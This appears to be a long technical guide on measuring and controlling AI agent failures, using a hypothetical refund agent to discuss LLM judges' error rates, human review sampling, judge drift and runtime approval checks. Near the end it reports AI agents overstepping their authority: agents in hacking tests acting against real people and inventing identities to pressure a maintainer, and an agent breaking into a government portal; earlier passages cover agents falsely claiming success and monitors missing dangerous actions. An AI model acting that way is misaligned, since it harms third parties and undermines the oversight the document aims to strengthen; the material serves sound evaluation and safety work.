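The most relevant measurements for refunds come from Im (2026), *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. Im ran agents on 90 airline and retail customer-service tasks, 2,160 runs in total, and had a model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcripts. Two people labelled a weighted sample of 120 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge was consistent, giving the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs, but it wrongly passed 39.9% of all runs and wrongly failed 1.8%. Since the people counted 56.8% of runs as correct, the judge caught only about 8% of the failed runs (its sensitivity) and passed 97% of the correct ones (its specificity).

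For the refund agent, which fails on 4% of tasks, this judge would flag 3.3% of tasks, which looks accurate. But the agent would have handled nearly all of the flagged tasks correctly, and if its true failure rate doubled to 8%, the rate on the dashboard would rise only to 3.5%.

A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a sensitivity of about 70% and a specificity of about 77%. It was far better at finding failures, but it would put the refund agent's failure rate at 25%. When Im added the company's policy to its prompt, it caught all 11 runs in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the records, compared with 5 without the policy, but it also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct runs as failures.

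A simple rule that compared whether a task called for a change to the records with whether one had happened did about as well as the strongest judge. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but missed 25 cases where a change was needed and the agent got its content or timing wrong. The refund team could use such a rule for returns that are clearly too late, but it wouldn't detect a refund of $80 instead of $8.

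Other studies report much better judges. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 used detailed criteria for each task and agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions. *iPrefBench* (2026) found 97% agreement on 100 runs of phone agents. Detailed criteria may explain part of the difference, but they don't always help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judge models could recognise runs in which a customer-service agent falsely claimed success. Even with the full specification of the right result, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

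The choice of model can also change the direction of the errors. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested six judging methods with five models on 931 human-labelled runs of phone agents. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time. In the cases that nearly every method got wrong, one model tended to reject successful runs and another to accept failed ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was the best predictor of an accurate success rate.

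A single agreement figure is therefore a poor guide to a judge's usefulness. If 4% of refunds fail, a judge that passes everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 96% of the time, while the judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity agrees only 94.4% of the time. Even a judge that was right about 96% of failed tasks and 96% of correct ones would put this agent's failure rate at 7.7% instead of 4%. Study design also affects agreement. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) counted cases that people found ambiguous as agreement with the judge, which raises the agreement figure.

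Some failures go uncounted even though the judge detects them. The coffee brand's judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation, and filed 113 of them under brand voice. The gate flagged none of these faults because it ignored the judge's scores and stopped a conversation only for technical failures or broken fixed rules. Zhang and colleagues studied one company's agent on generated test conversations, so their percentages may not apply elsewhere. The refund team can avoid this problem by giving its judge a category for every kind of failure in its definition and making each category count towards the verdict. It should also keep the judge separate from the runtime checks, since a measure based on a check can't detect the failures that check misses.

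### Combining human reviews with model verdicts

People can correct for the judge's mistakes by reviewing a sample of the 6,000 refunds instead of all of them. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's failure rate on all tasks and subtracts its average overcount in the reviewed sample. Suppose people review 600 randomly chosen refunds and find 24 failures where the judge flagged 48. The judge overcounted by 4 percentage points, so subtracting that from its 8% rate on all refunds gives an estimate of 8% − 4% = 4%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this method gives an unbiased estimate without calculating the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

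The estimate can still be less precise than one that ignores the judge, because the judge's mistakes add noise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the verdicts by an adjustable weight, so that a poor judge has less influence. This version is unbiased at any fixed weight.

The team can also choose which tasks to review according to the judge's verdict. It might review 200 of the 480 flagged refunds and 400 of the 5,520 that passed. It should find about 80 failures among the flagged tasks (40%) and three or four among those that passed (0.87%). Weighting each group by its share of all tasks gives 8% × 40% + 92% × 0.87% = 4%. Dividing the 84 or so failures by 600 would give 14%, because flagged tasks are overrepresented in the sample.

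With the same 600 reviews, the methods differ considerably in precision:

| Method | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction, random sample | 1.4% to 6.6% |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 2.0% to 6.0% |
| Human reviews alone, random sample | 2.4% to 5.6% |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight (about 0.35) | 2.7% to 5.3% |
| Sampling by the judge's verdict | 3.0% to 5.0% |

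These figures are calculated for the refund agent's judge. A better judge would make the methods that use it more precise. The last interval is rough because it depends on the three or four failures found among the passed tasks, and one failure more or fewer would change the estimate by 0.23 points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that using human labels to correct a judge isn't always better than using the labels alone. When seven models judged which chatbot answers people preferred, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than any corrected judge. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough to improve the estimate.

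Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the team reuses old reviews, as Lee and colleagues show. (They call a correct answer the positive result, so their "sensitivity" is specificity here, and vice versa.) Suppose the refund agent's true failure rate rises to 10% next month and the dashboard shows 12.5%. Subtracting last month's overcount of 4 points gives 8.5%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 10%.

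But Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which may not hold if the agent changes. When Fiedler had one model judge two other models' answers to biology questions, the judge's Youden's J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using the judge's error rates from one model's answers to correct both models' results could make the better model look worse. The refund team therefore needs new reviews if it switches its agent to a new model.

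#### Choosing tasks for review

Every task needs a known chance of being selected for review, including tasks run at night, abandoned conversations and refunds that the judge passed. Reviewing only complaints and suspicious cases is a good way to find failures, but it can't be used to estimate the failure rate. Reviewers should work from the shop's policy and records without seeing the judge's verdict, because it might influence them.

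*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a working scheme of this kind, in which people review about 300 texts each week that explain recommendations to users. The sample covers every decision the judge can make and oversamples new catalogue items, where the judge's accuracy is most likely to have changed. The refund team could also oversample new product categories, as long as it corrects for the oversampling when it calculates the failure rate.

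The team should also decide in advance how it will sample tasks for human review. Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier results don't influence which tasks people review next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). If a reviewer finds three wrong refunds for shoes and then looks at more shoes, the team should use those extra reviews to investigate the problem but leave them out of the estimate.

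### Labels that arrive late

Complaints and reversals can arrive weeks after the task, which makes recent performance look better than it is. Suppose they identify 20% of wrong refunds within a week and 60% within a month. If the agent's performance stays the same, tasks from a week ago will appear to have a third as many failures as tasks from a month ago. The team should assign each failure to the day of the task and compare days using only failures reported within the same period after the task, such as 14 days.

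Pan recommends watching faster signals in the meantime, such as how often users rephrase a request or the agent transfers them to a person. These signals are only correlated with failure. A falling transfer rate, for example, could mean the agent has improved or it now answers questions it should pass to a person. Pan would therefore use these signals for quick warnings and base the figure that managers review on a graded sample, updated weekly. Until the grades arrive, the dashboard should show the result as unknown instead of green.

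### Telling a changed judge from a changed agent

When a team replaces its judge's model, the estimated failure rate may change even though the agent hasn't. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced one version of Mistral Small with the next in a system that scored proposals. The new version gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked selection changed.

For the refund agent, a much smaller change would cause a false alarm. If a new version of the judge lowers specificity from 95% to 90%, the failure rate on the dashboard rises from 8% to 12.8%, while the agent still fails 4% of its tasks.

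*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with a fixed set of human-labelled examples, which the current judge regularly rescores. The examples and labels never change, so only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its scores and the labels. If the dashboard's alarm goes off and the gap stays the same, the agent or its incoming tasks have probably changed. If the gap shifts before the alarm or soon after it, Li attributes the alarm to the judge.

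In tests on ratings of text, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. It correctly attributed the effects of a stricter judging prompt in 110 of 120 runs. A conventional statistical test, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li's test limits the total chance of a false alarm no matter how often someone checks the results.

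The refund team could keep 300 old tasks for this purpose, including plenty of failures. It should also pin the judge's version where the provider allows this, and run the old and new versions side by side before switching. But a fixed set of tasks can't reveal every problem. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge can become less accurate when the tasks change, even if the judge stays the same. If the shop starts selling digital gift cards, only reviews of recent tasks will show whether the judge applies the refund rules for them correctly.

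### Decisions that survive the uncertainty

This budget may be too uncertain to be useful. Even with sampling by the judge's verdict, the estimate for the month ranges from about 180 to 300 failures, so the remaining budget could be anywhere from about 120 failures to none. The intervals also leave out reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly fail 1% of correct refunds, the estimated failure rate rises by about one percentage point, and more reviews of the same kind won't correct this error.

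The objection holds for close calls. The team can't tell from these data whether it has 40 failures left in its error budget or has already exceeded it by 10, so it shouldn't let a release depend on the difference. It also can't tell whether a new prompt has lowered the failure rate from 4% to 3.5%, because that would take more than 5,000 reviews of each version. Running both versions on the same requests in a test copy of the shop, and having people review the cases where the results differ, needs fewer reviews.

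The team can act on larger differences despite the uncertainty. At the agent's earlier failure rate of 7.3%, 600 reviews would give an interval of about 5.9% to 8.7%. The whole interval is above 5%, so the team can treat the agent as over budget and start fixing it. If the failure rate on the dashboard jumps from 8% to 20% and the judge hasn't changed, the corrected rate is between about 18% and 22% for any specificity from 93% to 97%. The team should undo its latest change without waiting for a better estimate.

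A team without this estimate would still have to make these decisions, perhaps from error codes, which miss silent failures entirely.

If the interval includes 5%, the team can pay for more reviews or accept that it doesn't know whether the failure rate is above or below 5%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many reviews, or 2,400 a month. At the earlier price of $4 per task for staff review, the extra 1,800 reviews add $7,200 to the monthly bill and don't directly prevent any failures. In the earlier example, spending $4,500 to review risky refunds before payment prevented 120 failures.

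## Using the error budget to set how strict runtime checks are

A runtime check automatically reviews a refund before payment to try to prevent a failure, because after payment a reviewer can only count the failure. Like any judge, the check lets some failed tasks through (escaped failures) and stops some sound work (false stops). A stricter check usually has fewer escaped failures and more false stops. The error budget helps the refund team decide how strict to make the check because it limits how many escaped failures the shop will tolerate.

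### Threshold, coverage and consequence

A team can make a check stricter by changing its threshold, its coverage or its consequence. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4, for example, makes the check stop more wrong refunds but also more correct ones.

Which tool calls a check examines can matter as much as its threshold. Suppose an agent makes five tool calls to handle each refund, and a check wrongly stops 4% of sound calls. If the check examines only the call that pays the refund, it wrongly stops 4% of sound tasks. If it examines all five calls and its mistakes are independent, it wrongly stops 1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18% of sound tasks. Most of the extra stops add no protection, because looking up an order moves no money.

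Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a runtime check that covers only riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and in auto mode a model approves or blocks these actions instead of the user. File reads and text searches skip the check because they can't change anything. Edits inside the project also skip it because the user can review them through version control.

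When the refund agent's check fires, the consequence could be any of these:

| Consequence | Effect on a task that is going wrong | Cost if the task was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Record | None | Almost nothing |
| Ticket | None | An operator's working time |
| Page | Usually none, but it may protect later tasks | An operator's evening or sleep |
| Hand over | An employee can correct it | The customer waits, and an employee spends time |
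| Stop | The wrong refund isn't paid, but the right one isn't either | The customer doesn't get a refund that was due |

A milder stop rejects the action, tells the agent why and lets it try something else. Auto mode works this way, so a false stop usually leads to only one more attempt. After three rejections in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks a person. OpenAI uses a similar check for its coding agent Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of rejections. However, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) warn in *The CASE Framework* that rejected attempts left in the agent's context can trigger a flood of retries, and they recommend trimming those attempts.

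A check should require more certainty for a severe response than for a mild one. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents a model that chooses between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. It argues that checks with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels send all uncertain cases to the user, who learns to approve them without scrutiny. *DreamGuard* (2026) sets separate thresholds for holding and blocking an action, calibrates both on runs known to be safe, and permits fewer false alarms for blocking. The refund team could similarly send a refund to an employee for review at a score of 0.7 and refuse it only at 0.95.

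Like checks, alerts have a threshold, coverage and a consequence, but their mistakes affect different people. Alerts that are too strict use up operators' attention, and false alarms may lead operators to respond slowly, while checks that are too strict waste customers' time and leave tasks unfinished. The recalculated alerts would page someone falsely about once every eight months, whereas even a moderate check could wrongly stop several refunds a day.

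The team should set the strictness of alerts and checks separately, although changing one can affect the other. Loosening a check lets more failures reach customers, which raises the burn rate. If an alert fires because too many refunds are wrong, tightening the check helps only if it can detect that kind of mistake.

### A limit on each kind of mistake

The team wants the fewest false stops that keep escaped failures within the error budget:

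minimise false stops, subject to escaped failures ≤ error budget

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, study the same problem for checks that block attacks on a language model. Each check is a language model that answers only "block" or "allow". It gives no score, so there is no threshold to move, and Jawad and colleagues adjust its instructions instead. They look for the instructions that block the fewest harmless requests while missing no more than a set share of attacks.

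A set of instructions might miss few attacks in a test by luck. To guard against this, Jawad and colleagues use two methods. In the simpler one, they write candidate instructions using one set of examples and test them on another. They calculate how high each candidate's true miss rate could plausibly be, and accept the candidate only if that figure is within the limit. In the other method, they use the test results to write better candidates, but restrict how much they learn from the results so that the guarantee still holds.

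Every accepted set of instructions stayed within its permitted miss rate on a third set of examples. As expected, a higher permitted miss rate let more harmless requests through. In one series of tests, the share rose from 78% to 89% as the permitted miss rate rose from 10% to 30%.

But instructions that stay within the limit can still block more harmless requests than necessary. With a 10% limit on missed attacks, one method chose instructions that missed 2% of attacks but let through only 58% of harmless requests, while the other method's instructions missed 6% and let through 84%. Jawad and colleagues leave open how to limit both kinds of mistake at once.

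The refund team needs that second limit because a check that stopped every refund would perfectly meet an objective that covered only escaped failures. In practice, strictness is more likely to rise in small steps. Every wrong refund involves a specific amount and customer, and gives someone a reason to tighten the check. But a false stop looks like a correct one in the log, and the customer who waited an extra day probably won't complain to the person who set the threshold.

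People also work around checks that interrupt them too often. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that this is why they let their automatic code reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules for programs such as Python, which allow nearly as much, at another 43%. These users were avoiding requests for approval, most of which probably concerned safe commands. A check catches nothing once people switch it off, so limiting false stops also helps keep it in use.

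Suppose the refund team decides that its check may wrongly stop at most 5% of all tasks over 30 days, or 300 of 6,000. To measure this, the team needs to judge stopped tasks as well as finished ones. If an employee later approves a refund exactly as the agent proposed it, the stop was probably a mistake, but people also approve bad actions. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request for approval was clearly dangerous, and 86% approved it. The refund team should have reviewers compare a sample of stopped refunds with the shop's policy instead of relying on approvals.

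### Two checks on 6,000 refunds

Suppose the shop has started selling more complicated products, and 10% of the agent's tasks would now fail without a check. Of 6,000 tasks, 600 would fail and 5,400 would be sound. The team is considering two checks. For now, it assumes a stopped task counts as neither an escaped failure nor a success.

| | No check | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failures caught | 0% | 60% | 90% |
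| Share of sound tasks stopped | 0% | 4% | 15% |
| Escaped failures (limit 300) | 600 | 240 | 60 |
| False stops (limit 300) | 0 | 216 | 810 |

Without a check, the agent has twice as many failures as its budget allows. Both checks bring escaped failures within the budget, but only check A also meets the limit on false stops.

Compared with no check, A prevents 360 failures and causes 216 false stops, or 0.6 per failure prevented. Moving to B prevents another 180 failures but adds 594 false stops, or 3.3 per failure prevented. A team that reported only escaped failures would prefer B, since just 1% of tasks would end in a wrong refund, but it would leave out the 27 customers a day whose correct refunds B had stopped.

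The share of failures that a check has to catch depends on the agent:

required catch rate = 1 − (tolerated failure rate ÷ failure rate without a check)

At a 10% failure rate, the check must catch at least 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 50% of failures. If a new model lowers the agent's failure rate to 6%, the check needs to catch only 17%, and the team can loosen it. If the operator leaves the threshold alone, the check will keep stopping sound refunds even though the budget no longer requires it. A can keep the agent within budget only while the unchecked failure rate stays below 12.5%.

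### When a stopped task counts as a failure

Customers who ask for a refund and don't get one may not care that a check prevented a mistake. If the team counts every stopped task as a failure, A has 240 + 576 = 816 failures and B has 60 + 1,350 = 1,410, both more than there would be with no check.

This would be true of any check. Stopping a bad refund turns one kind of failure into another, and stopping a good one adds a failure, so even a perfect check would leave the count at 600. On this definition, a check can help only if something useful happens after the stop.

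The definition of a failed task has a related problem, because it counts a needless transfer to a human as a failure. Counting A's 216 false stops this way would bring its failures to 456, which exceeds the budget. Since false stops now have their own objective, the team should count them only toward that objective.

Suppose employees take over the stopped tasks and, as in the earlier comparison, get 96% of them right. A then produces 240 + 23 = 263 failures, and B produces 60 + 54 = 114. A stays within budget if no more than 60 of its 576 stopped tasks (10%) end wrongly, and B does if no more than 240 of its 1,350 (18%) do.

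B now prevents more failures, but it sends employees 45 tasks a day to review instead of 19. At $4 per review, the extra 774 tasks cost $3,096 a month. If a failure costs $25 on average, the 149 failures that B avoids save $3,725. B is therefore worthwhile only if each of its 594 extra false stops costs less than about $1 in customers' time and goodwill, and A is clearly better if a false stop costs $9.

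The 96% may also be too optimistic for B. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests for approval. With B, 60% of the refunds sent to employees for review would have been fine without it, so employees too might start approving refunds without looking closely.

### Finding the threshold from logged tasks

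A and B could be the same check at two thresholds. To find out what each threshold would do, the team can replay finished tasks whose outcomes people have already judged. It runs the check on each task as if the agent were about to pay, and stores the score. It can then plot the share of failures caught against the share of sound tasks stopped. The invented results below are scaled to a month of 6,000 tasks, with A at 0.7 and B at 0.4:

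| Threshold | Failures caught | Sound tasks stopped | Escaped failures | False stops | Extra false stops per additional failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 0.8% | 420 | 43 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 48% | 2% | 312 | 108 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 4% | 240 | 216 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 6% | 180 | 324 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 9% | 120 | 486 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 15% | 60 | 810 | 5.4 |

Of these thresholds, only 0.7 meets both limits. At 0.8, the check would make half as many false stops but let through 12 more failures than the limit allows. The last column shows how many false stops each step towards a lower threshold adds per extra failure caught. The average between A and B is 3.3, but the final step adds 5.4.

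Of the 180 refunds that the check scores between 0.7 and 0.8, 72 (40%) are wrong, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that a refund has a 70% chance of being wrong. This is one reason a threshold copied from another company's documentation is unreliable.

The replay needs enough failures to estimate the miss rate precisely. Suppose it includes 100 failed tasks and the check misses 40 of them at a threshold of 0.7. The true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 49%, just below the permitted 50%. With 50 failed tasks and 20 misses, it could be as high as 53%, so the team couldn't be confident of staying within budget. If people review 600 random tasks a month and 10% of them are failures, it takes about seven weeks to collect 100 failures. The team should also confirm the threshold on a separate set of tasks, because the best result on one set is partly luck.

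A replay must also run the check against the shop's records as they were before the refund. If the check reads today's database, a rule against refunding an order twice would fire on every refunded order, because each one already has a refund recorded.

Once the replay looks good, the team can run the check on live traffic without enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting for this in Amazon's cloud service. The software evaluates every request against the new policy but only logs the result. Customers can apply the setting to one new policy while the others continue to block requests, so the refund team could keep its current check running during the trial.

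This method shows what the check would have stopped, but not what would have happened next. An agent whose refund is rejected might correct the amount, give up, or find another way to pay the same wrong refund. To find out, the team has to enforce the check, first in a test copy of the shop and then perhaps on a small share of real tasks.

The team should write down why it chose the threshold. A useful note would give both error rates, the number of failed and sound tasks behind them, the date, and the versions of the agent and the check. Later operators can then tell whether a threshold of 0.7 was chosen deliberately or left at a default, and whether the reasons for it still apply.

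### When no threshold meets both limits

If the unchecked failure rate rose to 20%, the refund agent would need a check that catches 75% of failures. At a threshold of 0.6, 360 failures would escape, and at 0.5, the check would wrongly stop 432 sound tasks. No threshold in between would meet both limits either. The team would have to improve the agent, give it easier work, change an objective or build a better check.

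Improving a check often requires giving it better evidence. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this on coding agents with 102 dangerous tasks. In each, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task is paired with a harmless one that has the same request and command, but a tool that does only what it should.

They gave one model different amounts of information and had it approve or block each command:

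| What the model could see | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and a prediction of the command's effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and the command's observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the model saw the full dialogue instead of the command alone, it prevented more harm but also blocked more harmless commands. Showing it a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm further but didn't help it recognise the harmless twins. Both error rates fell only when the system first ran the command in a sealed copy of the workspace and showed the model which files had changed.

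Wu and colleagues designed both the method and this benchmark, which hides the danger where reading the text doesn't reveal it. On a benchmark by other researchers, their system left harm in 6.7% of tasks, compared with 14.8–21.2% for six existing systems. This improvement is clear but much smaller than the one on their own tasks.

For refunds, the equivalent check reads the order record and calculates the amount due, instead of judging whether the conversation sounds right. It could also run the refund in an isolated test copy of the shop and inspect the result. It shouldn't make the real payment first, because the test copy protects only what is inside it, and the shop may not be able to recover the money.

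### Strictness by risk class

With one threshold for all refunds, a check is no stricter about an $800 error than an $8 one. Telukunta and colleagues propose varying a check's strictness with the risk of the task and the novelty of the request. They borrow the idea from control engineering, where a controller reacts more or less strongly depending on operating conditions, but they don't test it on agents. For the refund agent, this would mean a lower threshold for large refunds, and for refunds in new product categories until people have reviewed enough of them.

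The cost of each mistake can determine how strict to be in each class. In their work on code review, Trębacz and colleagues value a warning as follows:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A warning is worth raising if the result is positive. The refund team can rearrange this to find how many false stops it should accept for each failure caught:

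acceptable false stops per failure = (cost of a failure − cost of a review) ÷ (cost of a review + cost of a false stop)

If a failure costs $25 on average, a review $4 and a false stop $9, the formula gives 21 ÷ 13 ≈ 1.6. In the table of thresholds, moving to 0.7 adds 1.5 false stops per extra failure caught, which is within 1.6, while moving to 0.6 adds 1.8, which exceeds it. The formula therefore also gives a threshold of 0.7, although it won't always agree with the two limits.

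Now suppose small refunds are common and cheap to get wrong, while large ones are rare and expensive to get wrong. In the calculation below, we assume that neither the agent's accuracy nor the check's accuracy varies by refund class.

| Refund | Tasks | Average cost of a failure | Acceptable false stops per failure | Threshold chosen | Escaped failures | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
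| Under $50 | 4,800 | $10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 250 | 86 |
| $50 to $500 | 1,080 | $50 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 22 | 87 |
| Over $500 | 120 | $400 | 30 | 0.4 | 1 | 16 |
| All (rounded) | 6,000 | $25 | – | – | 272 | 190 |

Compared with a single threshold of 0.7, this arrangement reduces false stops from 216 to 190 but increases escaped failures from 240 to 272. The expected loss from escaped failures still falls from $6,000 to about $4,060 a month because they cost less on average.

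If the team considered only cost, it would set the threshold for small refunds at 0.9. That would let through 336 small-refund failures, more than the whole budget of 300, so the team has to use 0.8. The error budget counts every failure equally, so here it makes the team stricter with small refunds than the money at stake would justify.

Companies that use auto mode already set strictness by risk, though by judgement instead of a formula. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes three. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers deny the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health configured the check never to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode and verifies each call himself when a session can change live infrastructure.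 Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their experience is weak evidence of how well the check works, but their exceptions are sensible because they all concern actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people.

### Reading a deployed check's error rates

Anthropic has published both error rates for auto mode's check, so readers can see how it traded one off against the other. The check has two stages. A model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it flags the action, the model examines the same information again and reasons before deciding.

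| | Sound actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The middle column comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The last column comes from 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised.

Anthropic added the second stage, accepting about 10 more misses per 100 dangerous actions to get 8 fewer false stops per 100 sound ones. The rarer dangerous actions are, the more false stops this avoids for each extra miss. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure), 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones. The second stage lets about 10 more of them through and avoids about 8,100 false stops, or 780 for each extra miss. If one action in 100 is dangerous, it avoids only 77 for each extra miss. A company that would accept 780 interruptions to prevent one more dangerous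 action should use the first stage alone.

The lower false-stop rate also matters because agents take many actions. If the mistakes are independent, almost every session with 100 checked actions would have at least one false stop at a rate of 8.5%, compared with about a third of sessions at 0.4%.

The miss rate is much less certain than the false-stop rate because it comes from only 52 dangerous actions. A rate of 17% means about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic calls the check a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without approving its actions, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

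Error rates also depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's check for Codex approved 99.1% of real actions that users had approved, and caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped. Artificial cases may be easier to recognise, so its lower miss rate (9.7%, compared with Anthropic's 17%) may not mean that it is the better check. Anthropic's check missed only 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data.

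An outside test of auto mode produced far worse figures. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which covers 253 actions, auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 19.8% of the others. Wu and colleagues note that this test used requests with an ambiguous target or scope. The miss rate was high partly because some kinds of action never reach the model, but among the kinds that do, auto mode still missed 70.3% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority.

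Anthropic reports more favourable results in its newer work. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught only 13.6%. In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with artificial cases. Anthropic then gave the check more information about the environment it protects, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But Anthropic doesn't give a new false-stop rate alongside these figures, so it's unclear whether the check has become more accurate or only stricter.

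## Severe and irreversible failures that a budget averages away

A check that catches 90% of dangerous actions still misses one in ten, and the error budget counts each miss as one failure, however much harm it does. In the refund agent's earlier results, 6 of 6,000 tasks exposed private data to the wrong person. If these counted against the same budget as wrong refunds, they would use 2% of it, the same as six refunds that were each a few dollars short.

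### When failures are interchangeable

An error budget adds failures up, which makes sense only if they are roughly interchangeable. One failure has to do about as much harm as another, ten have to do about ten times as much harm as one, and good work later in the month has to make up for bad work earlier. Four possible failures of the refund agent meet these conditions to very different degrees:

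| Failure | Harm from one | Can the shop undo it? | Are ten about ten times as bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped reply | A moment's confusion | Yes, with a correction | Yes |
| Wrong refund | $25 on average | Usually, though overpayments are hard to recover | Roughly |
| Deleted order database | Every open order | Only from a recent backup | No, the first one does most of the damage |
| Disclosure of private records | One address or thousands | No | It depends on what each one reveals |

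Treynor Sloss, who founded site reliability engineering, has since narrowed his claims for error budgets. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write that budgets worked well for largely stateless web services, which keep nothing from one request to the next. If a page fails to load, the user reloads it and nothing else has changed. But Google's products can now also fail in ways that must never happen, such as privacy breaches and data loss, for which the paper uses the phrase "error budgets of zero". An agent that moves money and reads customers' records is more like these products than a stateless website.

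### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

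AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking and had given the agents internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted scope. The results therefore don't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use, and AISI says it can't yet estimate that.

In the test, 112 of 122 runs (91.8%) were clean, which looks acceptable as a success rate. A 90% objective would have allowed 12 failures, two more than occurred. The overall rate also hides a large difference between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44.

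A stricter target wouldn't necessarily help. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found three in which its model Claude broke into a real organisation, after a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. An objective of 99.99% would have allowed 14 such failures across those tests.

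The second incident involved a single run among billions. In June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file.

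Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and that the government called the impact "relatively minor". But neither noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs, and emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agrees that the breach might never have come to light without that email.

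No alert based on failure rate would have flagged this event. Even 1,000 similar breaches in a billion runs would be a rate of only one in a million. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unintended behaviour by its agents, so this wasn't its only incident, but the total is still tiny compared with the number of runs. A judge that read only the agent's answer about medical spending might also have marked the task as a success.

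### One budget with severity weights

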